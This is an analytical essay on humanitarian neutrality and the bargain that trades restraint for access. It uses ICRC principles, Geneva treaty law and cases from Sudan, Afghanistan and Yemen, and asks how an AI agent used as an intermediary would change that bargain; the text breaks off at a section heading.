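# AI agents and humanitarian neutrality: what scale and the absence of physical risk change

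## The humanitarian bargain: restraint in exchange for access and safety

Humanitarian neutrality means that an aid agency takes no side in a war or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. It is most closely associated with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which five Swiss citizens founded in Geneva in 1863 and which now works in more than 100 countries and contexts. ICRC staff visit prisoners, bring food and medicine across front lines, recover the dead and carry messages between separated families. Almost all of this work requires permission from an authority, meaning any state or armed group that controls territory or people and can grant or refuse entry.

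Neutrality helps a humanitarian agency get permission to reach people under an authority's control. The agency shows restraint, and in return the authority grants access and leaves the agency's staff unharmed. This exchange, the humanitarian bargain, developed around human beings, whom an authority can expel, detain, injure or kill. Whether it could also work with an AI agent as the intermediary depends on what each part of the exchange does and how well the exchange works among humans.

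### Neutrality, impartiality and independence

The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which consists of the ICRC, the national societies and their international federation, proclaimed seven Fundamental Principles in Vienna in 1965. Impartiality, neutrality and independence matter most to the bargain, and other agencies share them. The United Nations General Assembly adopted humanity, neutrality and impartiality for humanitarian assistance in 1991 and added independence more than a decade later. Jean Pictet, whose earlier book was the source of the Vienna text, explained the principles for the general public in a 1979 commentary, *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross*.

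Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, whichever side they are on, even if this makes the shares unequal. Pictet gives the example of someone with two pieces of bread who meets two travellers, one who has just eaten and one who has had nothing all day. Both pieces should go to the hungry traveller. In a war, most of the aid may likewise go to one side because most of the suffering is there, and the other side may well mistake this for favouritism. Pictet also distinguishes an agency's rules from its workers' conduct. An agency that withholds help from people of a particular race breaks the rule of non-discrimination, while a relief worker who favours a friend is partial even if the agency's rules are fair.

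Neutrality concerns the belligerents, and Pictet distinguishes a military and an ideological form. Under military neutrality, a hospital may not allow an observation post on its roof, and a national society may not collect money for national defence. Ideological neutrality means reserve towards every doctrine except the Red Cross's own. People often confuse neutrality with impartiality because both call for reserve, but a neutral person refuses to judge, while an impartial person judges by rules fixed in advance. A field surgeon is neutral when she gives no opinion on who started the war, and impartial when she decides by set rules which of the wounded to operate on first.

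Independence is freedom from control by governments, armed forces and other interested parties. Pictet calls it the guarantee of neutrality, since an agency that takes orders from one side cannot credibly stay out of the fight. He admits it is hard to keep. The Red Cross depends mainly on donations but must not let donors change its decisions by giving or withholding money. National societies also assist their own governments and obey their countries' laws, and in many countries the government appoints some of their leaders. Pictet considers such appointments acceptable as long as the government holds less than half the votes on the governing body.

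He also ranks the principles, treating humanity and help in proportion to need as ends, and neutrality and independence as means for securing "the confidence of all parties". In his view, neutrality has no ethical value in itself, and one can assess it only in relation to particular circumstances.

### A method, and the moral objection to it

The ICRC still holds this view. Its *Frequently asked questions* on neutrality describes neutrality as "an operational method" for reaching people trapped on all sides of a conflict, and denies that it is moral indifference to suffering. The reasoning is that if one side thought the ICRC favoured the other, it would refuse entry, and the people behind its lines would become unreachable. An ICRC contribution to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Does it still make sense to be neutral?* adds that feelings towards victims are not neutral, but that acting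 on those feelings requires political reserve.

Fiona Terry, who heads the ICRC's research centre on its operations, once wanted the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières to remove neutrality from its charter. She argued that staying neutral in the face of genocide puts oppressors and victims on an equal footing and ratifies the law of the strongest. She cited Bosnian Muslims in the 1990s who said that they needed arms, and that food and medicine only let them die in good health. About two decades later, she described on the ICRC's blog how she had changed her mind. Working for the ICRC in Myanmar, and studying its practice in Sudan and Afghanistan for two years, had convinced her that she had mistaken a way of operating for a moral position.

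Her best example comes from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Philippe Gaillard, who led the ICRC team in Kigali, went out by ambulance every day to look for survivors and had to pass militia roadblocks on the way back to the hospital. At each one he got out, sat down with the killers and talked politely to them for the sake of the wounded in the vehicle, and sometimes they let him through.

The example answers the charge of indifference, but it does not settle whether neutrality is right in every case. Neutrality is a method and has to be judged by its results, so someone who thinks that public accusation or armed force would save more people still has an argument. The ICRC has conceded this. Plattner (1996), in *ICRC neutrality and neutrality in humanitarian assistance*, wrote that non-neutral action is not bad in itself and may have other merits. Pictet said more starkly that nobody can be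 the champion of justice and of charity at once, and that the ICRC had chosen charity.

### What each party gives

The agency gives up four things, the first of which is voicing opinions about the war. The ICRC does not say which side is right or which government is legitimate. It also limits membership of its governing Assembly to Swiss nationals, on the theory that citizens of a traditionally neutral state are less likely to have a stake in any given war. The ICRC acknowledges that critics find this rule outdated.

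The ICRC also gives up most public denunciation. When its delegates see violations of the laws of war, they raise them in confidence with those responsible. The ICRC reserves the right to speak out when confidential talks have repeatedly failed, when violations are serious and continuing, when publicity may directly help the victims, or when its operations require public awareness. Authorities that hold prisoners therefore know that its restraint is conditional.

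The agency also gives up armed escorts and any other visible association with soldiers, as well as all work outside its mission, however honourable. Pictet mentions medical personnel in occupied territories who joined the resistance and spied or carried out sabotage. Their motives were patriotic, he writes, but they exposed many innocent people to reprisals and put at risk the trust that let relief work continue under occupation.

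The authority gives the agency entry to its territory, passage for people and goods, and protection, above all from attack by its own forces. It wants restraint in return because a commander who lets strangers through a checkpoint cannot be sure what they will see, whom they will tell, what they carry or whom they will help. Each restraint the agency accepts removes one of these worries.

An authority often gains something more tangible as well. *Debunkerising Acceptance*, an account of the ICRC's approach to security by Terry, Kiehl and colleagues, describes an unspoken understanding that aid relieves an armed group of part of the burden of governing by providing vital services to the population under its control. The understanding fails where the group does not care about the population. In the 1980s the Khmer Rouge kept aid agencies out of camps that it controlled on the Thai-Cambodian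 border. Agencies also could not get into parts of Afghanistan with many foreign fighters, who had no local constituency to look after. Some authorities want to tap the aid money or steer supplies to their clients, and they press agencies to go along with it. Restraint achieves rather little with such an authority, because it wants the agency to bend its principles.

### The exchange in treaty law

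Both halves of the bargain were once called "neutrality". The first Geneva Convention, of 1864, used the word for medical personnel's immunity from attack, and later conventions replaced it with "protection". Pictet describes the duty to stay out of military operations as the "counterpart" of this immunity, so medical staff whom the enemy must treat as neutral must also act neutrally.

The basic rule for civil wars is Article 3, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under *Geneva Convention IV*, an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC "may offer its services to the Parties to the conflict", and the parties may accept or decline. The article ends by stating that its application does not affect the parties' legal status. This addresses governments' fear that letting an agency deal with rebels means recognising them.

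Additional Protocol I of 1977, which covers international armed conflicts, sets out the exchange in much more detail. Under Article 70, when civilians outside occupied territory lack essential supplies, relief actions that are humanitarian and impartial "shall be undertaken, subject to the agreement of the Parties concerned". The parties may not treat an offer of such relief as interference in the conflict or an unfriendly act. Once they agree, they must let consignments, equipment and personnel through quickly, even when the aid is for the enemy's civilians, and they must protect the consignments. They may search the consignments and set technical conditions, but they may not divert the goods, and they may delay them only when urgently necessary in the interest of the civilians themselves.

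Article 71 applies the same logic to relief personnel, who need the approval of the party in whose territory they will work. That party must respect and protect them and help them as far as practicable. It may limit their activities or temporarily restrict their movements only in cases of imperative military necessity. In return, relief personnel may under no circumstances exceed the terms of their mission, and they must take account of the party's security requirements. The party may terminate the mission of anyone who does not respect these conditions.

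Neither article uses the word "neutral" or mentions public criticism of the authority. The law requires relief to be humanitarian and impartial, and relief workers to keep to their mission. An agency offers silence on top of these legal duties because an authority that can withhold agreement can ask for more than the treaty requires.

How freely an authority may refuse relief has been fiercely disputed. An occupying power must accept relief if the territory lacks supplies. Elsewhere relief requires consent, and in civil wars Article 18 of Additional Protocol II assigns that consent to the state, a rule that critics have strongly attacked. According to the ICRC's *IHL and Humanitarian Assistance*, it is now well established that a party may not withhold consent arbitrarily, but lawyers disagree on what makes a refusal arbitrary. Some would permit refusal only if civilians do not need the aid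 or the agency cannot deliver it impartially. Others consider a refusal arbitrary if it discriminates or breaches another obligation, such as the ban on starving civilians as a method of warfare. The ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all parties including armed groups, states the rule simply as a duty to allow and facilitate impartial relief, subject to a right of control.

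The authority has stronger remedies than the agency when the other side breaks the bargain. It can end a mission the same day a relief worker oversteps, and some authorities go much further, as the detention of United Nations staff in Yemen shows. When the authority breaks its word, the agency can protest or leave, and a court may take up the case years later.

### Acceptance as a security method

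In practice, aid workers cannot rely on the law to keep them safe. Many rely instead on acceptance, which is security that comes from the consent of armed parties and communities rather than from guards or armour. Terry and colleagues call acceptance the first pillar of the ICRC's security model.

Acceptance takes daily work. The ICRC asks both governments and armed groups for formal approval of its presence. Before moving in an area, its teams notify the local authorities and wait for permission. They explain who they are and what they want, so that nobody suspects a hidden agenda, and they try to behave the same way everywhere, because people more easily trust an organisation they can predict. Staff judge how they stand with each group by which subjects they can raise, whom they may talk to, and how often and in what form.

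The result usually falls between full acceptance and rejection. Terry and colleagues describe this as a spectrum, with tolerance at the midpoint. One authority may fully accept an agency while another a few kilometres away barely accepts it, and the agency's position shifts with events, some of them outside its control.

Armoured vehicles, armed escorts and heavily guarded compounds can undermine an agency's effort to win consent, and payments for security services may fuel violence and tie the agency to whoever provides them. But an agency that relies on acceptance alone may expose its staff to dangers it did not foresee, so the ICRC looks for a balance between acceptance and protective measures in each place.

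Several trends have made consent harder to obtain. The number of civil wars rose from around 30 at the end of the 1990s to around 100 by about 2020, and more than a third of them had three or more parties. Many armed groups have no firm chain of command, so fighters at a checkpoint may not honor a promise their leader made. Counter-terrorism laws restrict contact with some groups. Technology also makes armed groups suspicious. After targeted missile strikes killed its leader and other senior members, Al Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, tightly limited who could enter its territory and what communications equipment they could bring.

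### From Goma to Kinshasa

In the ICRC's favourite example of the bargain, from May 2025, the parties to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo jointly asked it to act as a neutral intermediary. The ICRC reports that, as a result, 1,359 disarmed Congolese soldiers and their families travelled safely from Goma, in the east, to the capital, Kinshasa, nearly 2,000 kilometres away across an active front line. *Neutrality in war*, an earlier ICRC account, mentions "hundreds" of disarmed members of the armed forces and the national police, and states that everyone travelled voluntarily. The later figure may be a final total, and may count police officers as soldiers.

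Those who let the soldiers go were returning trained men to an enemy, so they had to know that the men were unarmed and that the transport would serve no other purpose. The Congolese authorities had to know that the unarmed soldiers, with their wives and children, would not be attacked on the way. An escort from either side would have alarmed the other. The ICRC could act as an intermediary because it had no forces of its own and had voiced no opinion on who should hold Goma, and because both sides had reason to expect it to do only what they had agreed.

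The ICRC claims that without its neutral status the two parties would not have entrusted the operation to the same organisation. This is plausible, but the ICRC is judging its own work, and nobody can rerun the transfer with a less neutral intermediary. Both parties also wanted the transfer to happen, so the case is good evidence that neutrality lets enemies carry out a deal they both want, but much weaker evidence about what neutrality achieves with an authority that would prefer to keep an agency out.

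### How badly authorities keep their half

The bargain often fails to protect aid workers. The Aid Worker Security Database, maintained by the research group Humanitarian Outcomes, records major attacks on aid workers worldwide and lists 907 victims for 2025, the highest number so far. Of these, 350 died, 322 were injured but survived, and 235 were kidnapped, according to a United Nations statement in allAfrica's *World Humanitarian Day 2026* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Attacks on aid workers hit record high in 2025, UN says* (2026) puts the 2024 total at 833, although more of those victims died (387). Gaza accounted for 186 of the deaths in 2025 and Sudan for 71, together almost three quarters of the total. The database had recorded another 82 deaths in 2026 by 19 August.

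These numbers show that humanitarian status does not work as a shield, but they are much weaker evidence about whether neutrality protects those who practise it. The database pools strictly neutral agencies with others that are not neutral, and a yearly total does not account for how many people were working or how close they were to the fighting. For example, the ICRC's workforce grew from around 14,000 in 2015 to some 20,000 in 2020, and its records show that the rate of harm per staff member fell to about a third of the earlier level while the worldwide count of attacks was rising.

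Terry and colleagues attribute part of that fall to reduced exposure and warn against drawing conclusions about acceptance from the numbers alone, so it would be wrong to credit neutrality with it. Where an armed group rejects aid workers outright, or where an area is too dangerous to enter, as in much of south-central Somalia, agencies record no attacks because they have no staff there. Agencies can improve their own figures in the same way through remote management, which means running aid work from a safe place through local staff or partners who remain in danger.

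Restraint can persuade a commander not to order an attack on an aid convoy, but it does not protect aid workers from a commander who does not care what else he hits. The ICRC judged that only about a fifth of its security incidents in the three years to 2020 involved deliberate targeting. A shell or drone that hits a residential building kills neutral aid workers along with everyone else, and the United Nations partly blames the spread of cheap armed drones for the toll of 2025.

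Attackers have also deliberately killed people whose neutrality was not in doubt. Gunmen shot dead an ICRC water engineer in Afghanistan in March 2003, and two attacks on the ICRC in Baghdad followed within months. Terry connects these attacks with the years after 11 September 2001, when the United States declared that everyone was either with it or with the terrorists, and the idea of a neutral party lost support. The ICRC kept talking to all sides and, in her account, earned at least grudging acceptance. A proper test of neutrality would compare agencies that practise it with agencies that do not, in the same places and with similar numbers of staff at risk, but the published totals do not allow this. The case that neutrality helps agencies gain access is therefore considerably stronger than the case that it keeps their staff physically safe.

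### An AI agent as the intermediary

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. It runs on a model, a single set of numbers called weights, which are learned in training and determine how it responds to any input. Each running use of the model is a copy. Thousands of copies with the same weights can run at once, in different places and languages.

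An agent's developer is the organisation that trains the model, and its deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. If an aid agency used a company's model to answer displaced people's questions about food distribution, or to exchange messages with a local commander about a convoy's passage, the company would be the developer and the aid agency the deployer.

Such an agent could show much of the restraint the bargain requires. It can decline to say who is right in a war, keep a conversation confidential and stay within a defined task. But it differs from Gaillard at the roadblock in two ways that could affect whether the exchange would still work. First, the militiamen he spoke to could have detained or killed him. An authority cannot do this to an AI agent, which has no body, although it may still be able to act against the people and equipment around the agent.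 Second, Gaillard could be at only one roadblock at a time, and if he misjudged a situation, his colleague elsewhere might judge it better. Copies of one model can deal with every party to a war at once, and they are prone to correlated errors, which tend to occur together because of a common cause such as shared weights or instructions.

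## How the risk of expulsion, detention and death enforces restraint

When an aid agency and an armed group agree to let a convoy pass, nobody can enforce the agreement for them. Treaties set out duties for both, but no court can reliably hear a complaint while the trucks are waiting, and none has officers who could free a jailed nurse. Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps only as long as doing so serves it better than breaking the agreement. Whether a humanitarian agreement holds in a given place therefore depends on what each side would lose if the other stopped cooperating.

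### What an authority can do to an agency

The mildest sanction is delay. The Houthis, the armed movement that rules Sanaa and much of northern Yemen, require approval for everything from holding a workshop to moving staff on already approved projects, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthi Detentions Halting Aid in Crisis Hit Yemen* (2026). Delay takes an authority almost no effort and can end the day the agency complies. Refusing visas is more severe, because an authority can use it to keep out particular people or slowly empty a mission of its foreign staff. *Tough choices for agencies expelled from Darfur* (Kleinman, 2009) describes how Sudan's government obstructed visas, customs clearances and the hiring of local staff without closing a single programme.

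Expulsion ends an agency's work altogether, and the agency often loses property too. When Sudan expelled agencies in 2009, it also confiscated their computers and files, which made it very hard to hand the work over to anyone else. Detention and violence, which harm individuals as well as programmes, are more severe still.

This order fits foreign staff better than local staff. An authority does not issue visas to its own people and seldom expels them, so for a local worker the next step after delay may be detention. Most aid workers are local. According to OCHA's *Sudan* (2009), a report by the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office, the expulsions affected 7,610 staff in northern Sudan, including Darfur, and only 308 were foreigners.

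Milder sanctions are also more believable threats. An authority loses an agency's hospitals if it expels the agency, but it can punish a small breach by holding a container at customs for three weeks, with very little harm to itself.

### Two conditions for keeping the bargain

Suppose that an agency could gain something by a partisan act, such as telling one side where the other keeps its artillery. Let G be what the agency would gain, q the chance that the authority catches it, and L the loss of access and safety that would follow. The agency does better by keeping its restraint if

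G ≤ q × L

The right-hand side is the expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. An authority can raise it by punishing harder, which increases L, or by watching more closely, which increases q. This is one reason authorities search cargo and ask who is travelling where.

The authority keeps its own promise if the agency's service is worth more to it than seizing or attacking the staff. The service provides food and medicine, takes over part of the work of governing, and may earn the authority a good name for cooperating with aid agencies. Seizing or attacking staff can bring ransom, vehicles and prisoners to trade, remove witnesses, and spread fear through arrests.

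The numbers in this example are invented. An agency runs clinics in a valley controlled by an armed group and treats 20,000 patients a year there. A government officer offers to let the agency open a hospital on the government's side of the front line, which would treat another 6,000 patients a year, if its drivers report the positions of the group's guns. If the group finds out, the agency will lose the clinics, and the group may jail or shoot its staff. The agency's director considers the danger to staff as bad as losing care for another 10,000 patients a year. So G is 6,000 patients a year and L is 30,000.

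| Situation (invented numbers) | q | L | q × L | Does restraint pay, with G = 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in the valley, group watches closely | 0.40 | 30,000 | 12,000 | Yes |
| Staff in the valley, group watches less | 0.25 | 30,000 | 7,500 | Yes |
| Nobody in the valley to harm, group watches less | 0.25 | 20,000 | 5,000 | No |
| Staff in the valley, group hardly watches | 0.10 | 30,000 | 3,000 | No |

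The middle two rows differ only in physical exposure, which is whether the agency has people the group can expel, detain, injure or kill. In these rows, the director refuses the offer if the agency has staff in the valley and accepts it otherwise. But exposure is only part of what restrains him. If the group watched closely, the clinics alone would be enough to make him refuse, since 0.40 × 20,000 is 8,000. Replacing the staff with an AI agent would remove the 10,000 from L and leave the rest, although an authority might still find ways to hurt the companies behind the agent.

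Suppose the clinics save the armed group $2 million a year in spending and lost goodwill, and the group could make $500,000 by stealing the vehicles and ransoming two doctors. It therefore leaves the doctors alone. If the government then offered to exchange captured commanders for the doctors, and the group valued those commanders at $3 million, it would have a reason to seize the doctors, even though they had done nothing differently.

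Real agencies do not decide this way, and most directors would refuse to spy even if the calculation favored it. The commander cannot see their principles, but he can see that the agency has a hospital and two hundred people within his reach and wants to keep both. The first inequality is therefore a better explanation of why a suspicious authority might trust an agency than of how the agency decides. It also omits how long the agency plans to stay. An agency that hopes to stay for ten years has more future access to lose than one with a six-month grant, so the same threat restrains it more.

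### Staff as hostages

People have long made promises believable by letting the other side hold something they value. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling noted that the ancients exchanged hostages for this purpose. He also imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises silence, but once free he has no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a disgraceful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then ruin him if he talked, which would make the promise credible.

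Oliver Williamson applied the idea to commerce in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may have to build special equipment for one customer, which becomes useless if the customer cancels the order. If the customer pledges something that it will forfeit by cancelling, the supplier can safely invest and charge a lower price. Williamson noted that the supplier may then look for a pretext to keep the pledge, so the best hostage is something the giver values highly and the holder has no use for. His example was a king who loves his two daughters equally and does better to send the plain one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

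Aid workers in the field often serve rather well as a pledge of their agency's restraint, because the agency values them highly and a commander ordinarily has no use for, say, a midwife beyond midwifery. Vehicles, cash and radios make worse pledges because a commander can use them himself.

The resemblance to hostages has limits. Agencies send staff to do work such as running a clinic, not to serve as a pledge, and the assurance their presence gives the commander is a by-product. The Geneva Conventions forbid hostage-taking, so no authority can openly treat staff as hostages. Foreign staff can also usually leave. And the person who makes the promise is often not the one who would suffer if it were broken. When a head office in Europe considers denouncing a commander who could arrest a local driver in response, that risk restrains the head office only as far as it cares about the driver.

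The pledge is also one-sided, because the agency puts its people within the authority's reach and the authority gives no security in return. The authority's only incentive to keep its promise is that it wants the agency's services. Events in Sudan, Afghanistan and Yemen show how easily that incentive can fail.

### Sudan, 2009

On 4 March 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, for war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur. Within hours, Sudan began expelling aid organisations. According to Kleinman, the government revoked the licences of ten international organisations that day and expelled three more over the following days. It also disbanded three Sudanese organisations. The sixteen employed 6,500 people in Darfur, nearly 40 per cent of the region's aid workers. OCHA estimated that 1.5 million people would lose health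 and nutrition services, 1.16 million water and sanitation services, and 1.1 million food aid.

Sudan said it expelled the thirteen international organisations because they had given information to the court. IRIN (2009), a humanitarian news service, quoted the head of the government's aid commission as threatening to expel others if investigators found evidence against them. The timing suggests that this was not a simple case of an authority discovering a breach and punishing it. Reeves (2009), in *Darfur, an ICC Arrest Warrant, and the Humanitarian Imperative*, considered the expulsions a well-planned response to a ruling that everyone expected. Reeves was an advocate and a fierce critic of the government, but officials are unlikely to have completed thirteen separate investigations on the afternoon of the warrant. Kleinman adds that the government had long disliked agencies that worked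 on sexual violence or spoke out in public.

An authority that punishes agencies for things they have not done weakens its own deterrent. Let f be the chance that it punishes an agency which has kept its restraint. Staying neutral then avoids only the difference between the two risks, and the agency's condition becomes

G ≤ (q − f) × L

A director who expects to lose the clinics anyway has less reason to protect them by behaving well. In the invented example, if q is 0.40 and f is 0.25, the right-hand side falls from 12,000 to 4,500, which is less than the 6,000 on offer.

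The agencies that remained in Darfur did not become bolder, however. Global Issues' *POLITICS-SUDAN* (2009) reported that they declined to comment on the expulsions, and a World Vision adviser called speaking about events "a risky business". They may have thought that f was low for an agency that gave no offence at all. An agency that does not know why others were punished has reason to avoid anything that might have been the cause. Arbitrary punishment can therefore keep agencies largely silent even where it gives them no good reason to be neutral.

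The expulsions also show how the authority's side of the arrangement can fail. The government insisted it could provide all essential services together with Sudanese organisations. A joint assessment with the UN found critical gaps, and by mid-April 460,000 people still had no access to health care. But those people lived in Darfur, and the president, whom the warrant charged with crimes against Darfur's population, may have placed little value on their clinics.

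He also had reason to expect that others would replace much of the expelled organisations' work. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, arranged to feed the 1.1 million people through March and April, partly through local committees. The UN children's agency paid the organisations' former health workers to keep clinics open. An authority's expected loss is therefore the value of the service multiplied by the chance that it will actually stop. If the armed group in the example expected only a 20 per cent chance of losing its $2 million clinics, its expected loss would be $400,000, less than the $500,000 it could make from the vehicles and the ransom.

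Kleinman recognised that if other agencies rushed in to fill the gaps, the government might conclude that it could act against aid organisations with impunity. Some agencies held back for this reason. But impartiality was a reason to step in, because need in Darfur had just risen sharply. A threat to leave is less believable when it comes from an agency that follows this principle closely.

### Afghanistan, 2004

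On 2 June 2004, attackers ambushed a clearly marked Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) car in the Afghan province of Badghis and killed five MSF staff. MSF had worked in Afghanistan for 24 years, under every government of the period, and had about 1,400 Afghan and 80 foreign staff in 13 provinces. Eight weeks after the ambush, it announced that it was closing all its programmes in the country.

MSF officials gave their reasons in *Transcript of Press Conference held in Kabul, Afghanistan on July 28, 2004* (2004). Government investigators had told MSF they had credible evidence against local commanders, but the authorities had arrested suspects and then released them. A man who claimed to speak for the Taliban had also accused MSF of working for the Americans and declared it a future target. Marine Buissonnière, MSF's secretary general, said that its teams travel unarmed and that "the only protection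 we have is the guarantee from the party in presence", which is almost exactly the authority's half of the bargain.

The Afghan health ministry clearly valued the service, and its officials mourned the dead with MSF and wanted the charity to come back. If a single decision-maker had weighed the clinics against the gains from an ambush, the bargain would probably have held. But the suspects were local commanders, who may have had little stake in a national health programme and who bore none of the ministry's loss when it closed. The condition has to hold for whoever commands the armed men on a particular road, or someone above that commander must be willing and able to punish an attack. MSF concluded that the government lacked either the will or the ability to do so.

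Other armed actors had made MSF's restraint harder to recognise. In May 2004 the charity complained that the US-led coalition had distributed leaflets in southern Afghanistan linking continued aid to information about the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, had called aid groups "force multipliers" in 2001, and MSF reported that armed soldiers in civilian clothes were driving white cars and offering health care. This raises f in the inequality, because an agency can stay strictly neutral and still look like part of one side. The evidence that this confusion caused these deaths is weak. Investigators told MSF they did not believe the Taliban were involved, and MSF's director of operations, Kenny Gluck, said the charity had no reason to think the killers had chosen it because it was MSF.

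By withdrawing, MSF imposed a sanction of its own. Gluck denied that the charity was leaving to make a political point, but he named what would have to change before it returned, starting with action against the killers and a retraction of the Taliban's threat. But the sanction fell on patients and on a ministry that had wanted MSF to stay, and hardly at all on the commanders under suspicion.

Gluck also said that MSF's volunteers accept some risk as part of the work, and that the charity asks only for a framework in which armed men do not regard them as legitimate targets. Danger can encourage restraint only within such a framework. If aid workers are killed regardless of how they behave, the danger gives them a reason to leave but no reason to act with restraint while they stay.

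### Yemen since 2024

The Houthis have detained so many UN staff that Yemen is the clearest test of aid workers as hostages. In June 2024 they arrested dozens of people who worked for aid and civil society organisations, including at least 13 UN employees. They detained at least eight more UN staff in January 2025, just after the United States again designated them a terrorist organisation, and at least 19 on 31 August 2025, three days after an Israeli strike killed their prime minister. After another ten arrests that December, UN spokesman Dujarric put the total at 69 (*Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, 2025). WFP's figures for the same month total 72.

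The Houthis were holding 73 UN personnel in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026). They released two people in October. At the end of that month, the UN announced that Mohammad al-Shami, a human rights employee held since June 2024, had died in custody, the second UN employee to do so. The UN then counted 70 serving and five former staff in detention, according to The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody*. The most recent figure, "around 70", comes from Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026), dated 25 November. Some of those in custody may face execution. Since 18 August 2026, the Houthis have sent at least eight aid and human rights workers for prosecution on espionage-related charges that carry the death penalty, according to Human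 Rights Watch's *Yemen* (2026). The UN maintains that its staff, including Yemenis, are immune from legal process for their official acts, but it cannot enforce this in Sanaa.

Restraint did little to protect these people. One UN employee told Human Rights Watch that a detained colleague had shared everything with the authorities and asked permission for every activity. The wife of a public health expert said that the Houthi health ministry had approved and supervised all his projects; the Houthis hid his whereabouts for seven months. In November 2025 the Houthis raided the offices of every international group in their territory, including MSF and the ICRC, which are about as strictly neutral as any agency. The chance that a restrained agency would be punished, f, was evidently high.

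There are two accounts of why the Houthis detain aid workers. In Arab News' *How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen’s humanitarian lifeline*, Maysaa Shuja'aldeen of the Sanaa Center for Strategic Studies said that some senior Houthis, including the movement's leader, sincerely believe aid workers are spies. Shuja'aldeen said they cannot see why foreigners would pay to feed Yemenis, and when they find a routine email about conditions in the country on a seized laptop, they take it as proof. In the same article, Riyad Al-Dabii, a Yemeni human rights activist, said the Houthis arrest one, two or three employees whenever they want to apply pressure, and then impose their conditions.

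Both may be true of different people in the movement, but they have different consequences for neutrality. A commander who mistakes aid workers for spies might in principle learn better, though assessing needs does involve gathering information about places and people. One who wants prisoners to bargain with will not be deterred by their innocence. The record of releases partly supports Al-Dabii. Jordan's government obtained the release of a Jordanian deputy head of UNICEF's Yemen office within days, and Dutch diplomats, with help from Oman, freed a Yemeni-Dutch embassy officer after about ten months. The New Arab cautions that the circumstances differed. Still, such interventions give the Houthis reason to think that a detained aid worker is worth something to a foreign government. Williamson's argument implies that this is dangerous because a captor who can trade a hostage has a reason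 to seize her, whatever she or her employer has done.

The value of aid to the Houthis seems to have fallen at the same time. Shuja'aldeen argues that they used to avoid seriously confronting aid organisations because international pressure on their enemies was useful to them. During the war in Gaza they gained prominence abroad, began to feel immune to criticism and became much readier to arrest people. This is one analyst's reading, but the arrests continued after the aid stopped, when the Houthis would have had good reason to change course if they had valued the food highly. WFP suspended its work in Houthi-held areas in late August 2025, and the Houthis arrested ten more UN staff in December. In January 2026 the agency ended the contracts of all 365 of its staff there, a decision that an official quoted in L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* attributed partly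 to funding. Five months later the UN counted four more detainees than before.

The effect on the population is easier to see than the effect on the Houthis. In Saada, a northern governorate, 15 UN and other aid organisations were working in 14 districts in July 2024. A year later, two remained, in three districts. Human Rights Watch attributes the decline to several causes, including American aid cuts and the terrorist designation, so the arrests account for only part of it.

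### When fear produces obedience

The risk of expulsion, detention or death deters acts that are merely unwelcome to the authority as well as partisan ones. An agency that will not report gun positions for fear of arrest may, for the same reason, keep quiet about a massacre, close a programme for rape survivors or let officials decide who gets food. The risk then distorts the principles it was supposed to protect. An agency is no longer neutral if it criticises only those who cannot hurt it. It gives up impartiality if it lets a commander draw up the list of recipients, and independence if it lets him choose the staff.

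Some evidence supports the aid agencies' critics. Human Rights Watch's sources describe years of Houthi interference in hiring, bids for contracts and lists of beneficiaries. World Health Organization employees told Al-Dabii that their laptops and phones are inspected every week. Arab News warns that workers may avoid sensitive assignments and that organisations may collect less information. Sadeq Al-Wesabi, a journalist and former UN employee, told The New Arab that the UN had put continuing to operate and preserving its relations with the Houthis ahead of seriously defending its staff. Writing about Sudan, Kleinman asked at what point humanitarian action becomes so "neutered" that it simply serves the regime in power.

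Silence does not guarantee good relations. Houthi officials accused the UN of bias because it condemned the arrests without denouncing the Israeli strike on their ministers, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Nine more UN staff detained by Houthis in Yemen*. To satisfy them, the UN would have had to denounce the strike as well as keep quiet about the arrests.

The agencies can reasonably defend their restraint as a way to keep access. The ICRC chose public reserve for this reason, and the UN gives a similar one for continuing to talk to the Houthis. In June 2026 the UN secretary-general said dialogue was important for freeing the detainees and resuming aid. Agencies have also sometimes refused to give in. In 2019 WFP partially suspended its aid in Yemen, and its head told the UN Security Council that the Houthis were taking food from hungry children. MSF publicly criticised the Afghan government,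 the Taliban and the American-led coalition on the day it announced it was leaving Afghanistan.

This shows that exposed agencies can still speak, but outsiders find it very hard to tell prudent reserve from fear, because the agency is silent in either case. The best evidence is whether an agency has announced beforehand what would make it speak or leave, and whether it then does so. The ICRC has published such conditions. Kleinman urged the agencies in Sudan to agree on common conditions before the government imposed further restrictions, so that it could not play one agency off against another. A common position would also make it harder for an authority to count on other agencies as replacements.

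Even a firm position depends on staff being able to leave, and local staff mostly cannot. When the Houthis raided a UN compound in Sanaa in October 2025, they held 12 foreign employees there, whom the UN later flew out. The Houthis also freed five Yemenis detained in the raid, but other Yemeni colleagues remained in prison. WFP has closed its operations in the north, so it no longer has a programme there to protect by keeping quiet, but at the beginning of October 2026 the Houthis still held 38 of its employees.

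## What happened when aid agencies moved their staff out of danger

Aid agencies often respond to danger by moving their foreign staff out and directing the work from somewhere safer. They were already doing this in Somalia, Afghanistan and Sudan in the 1980s and 1990s. This practice, called remote management, is the closest thing to a human test of what physical exposure contributes, because decision-makers are no longer where an armed group can seize them. The test is imperfect, both because local staff and partners still face the danger and because managers who leave can no longer observe conditions on the ground directly, so a change in their work may come from distance rather than safety.

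### How agencies direct aid from a distance

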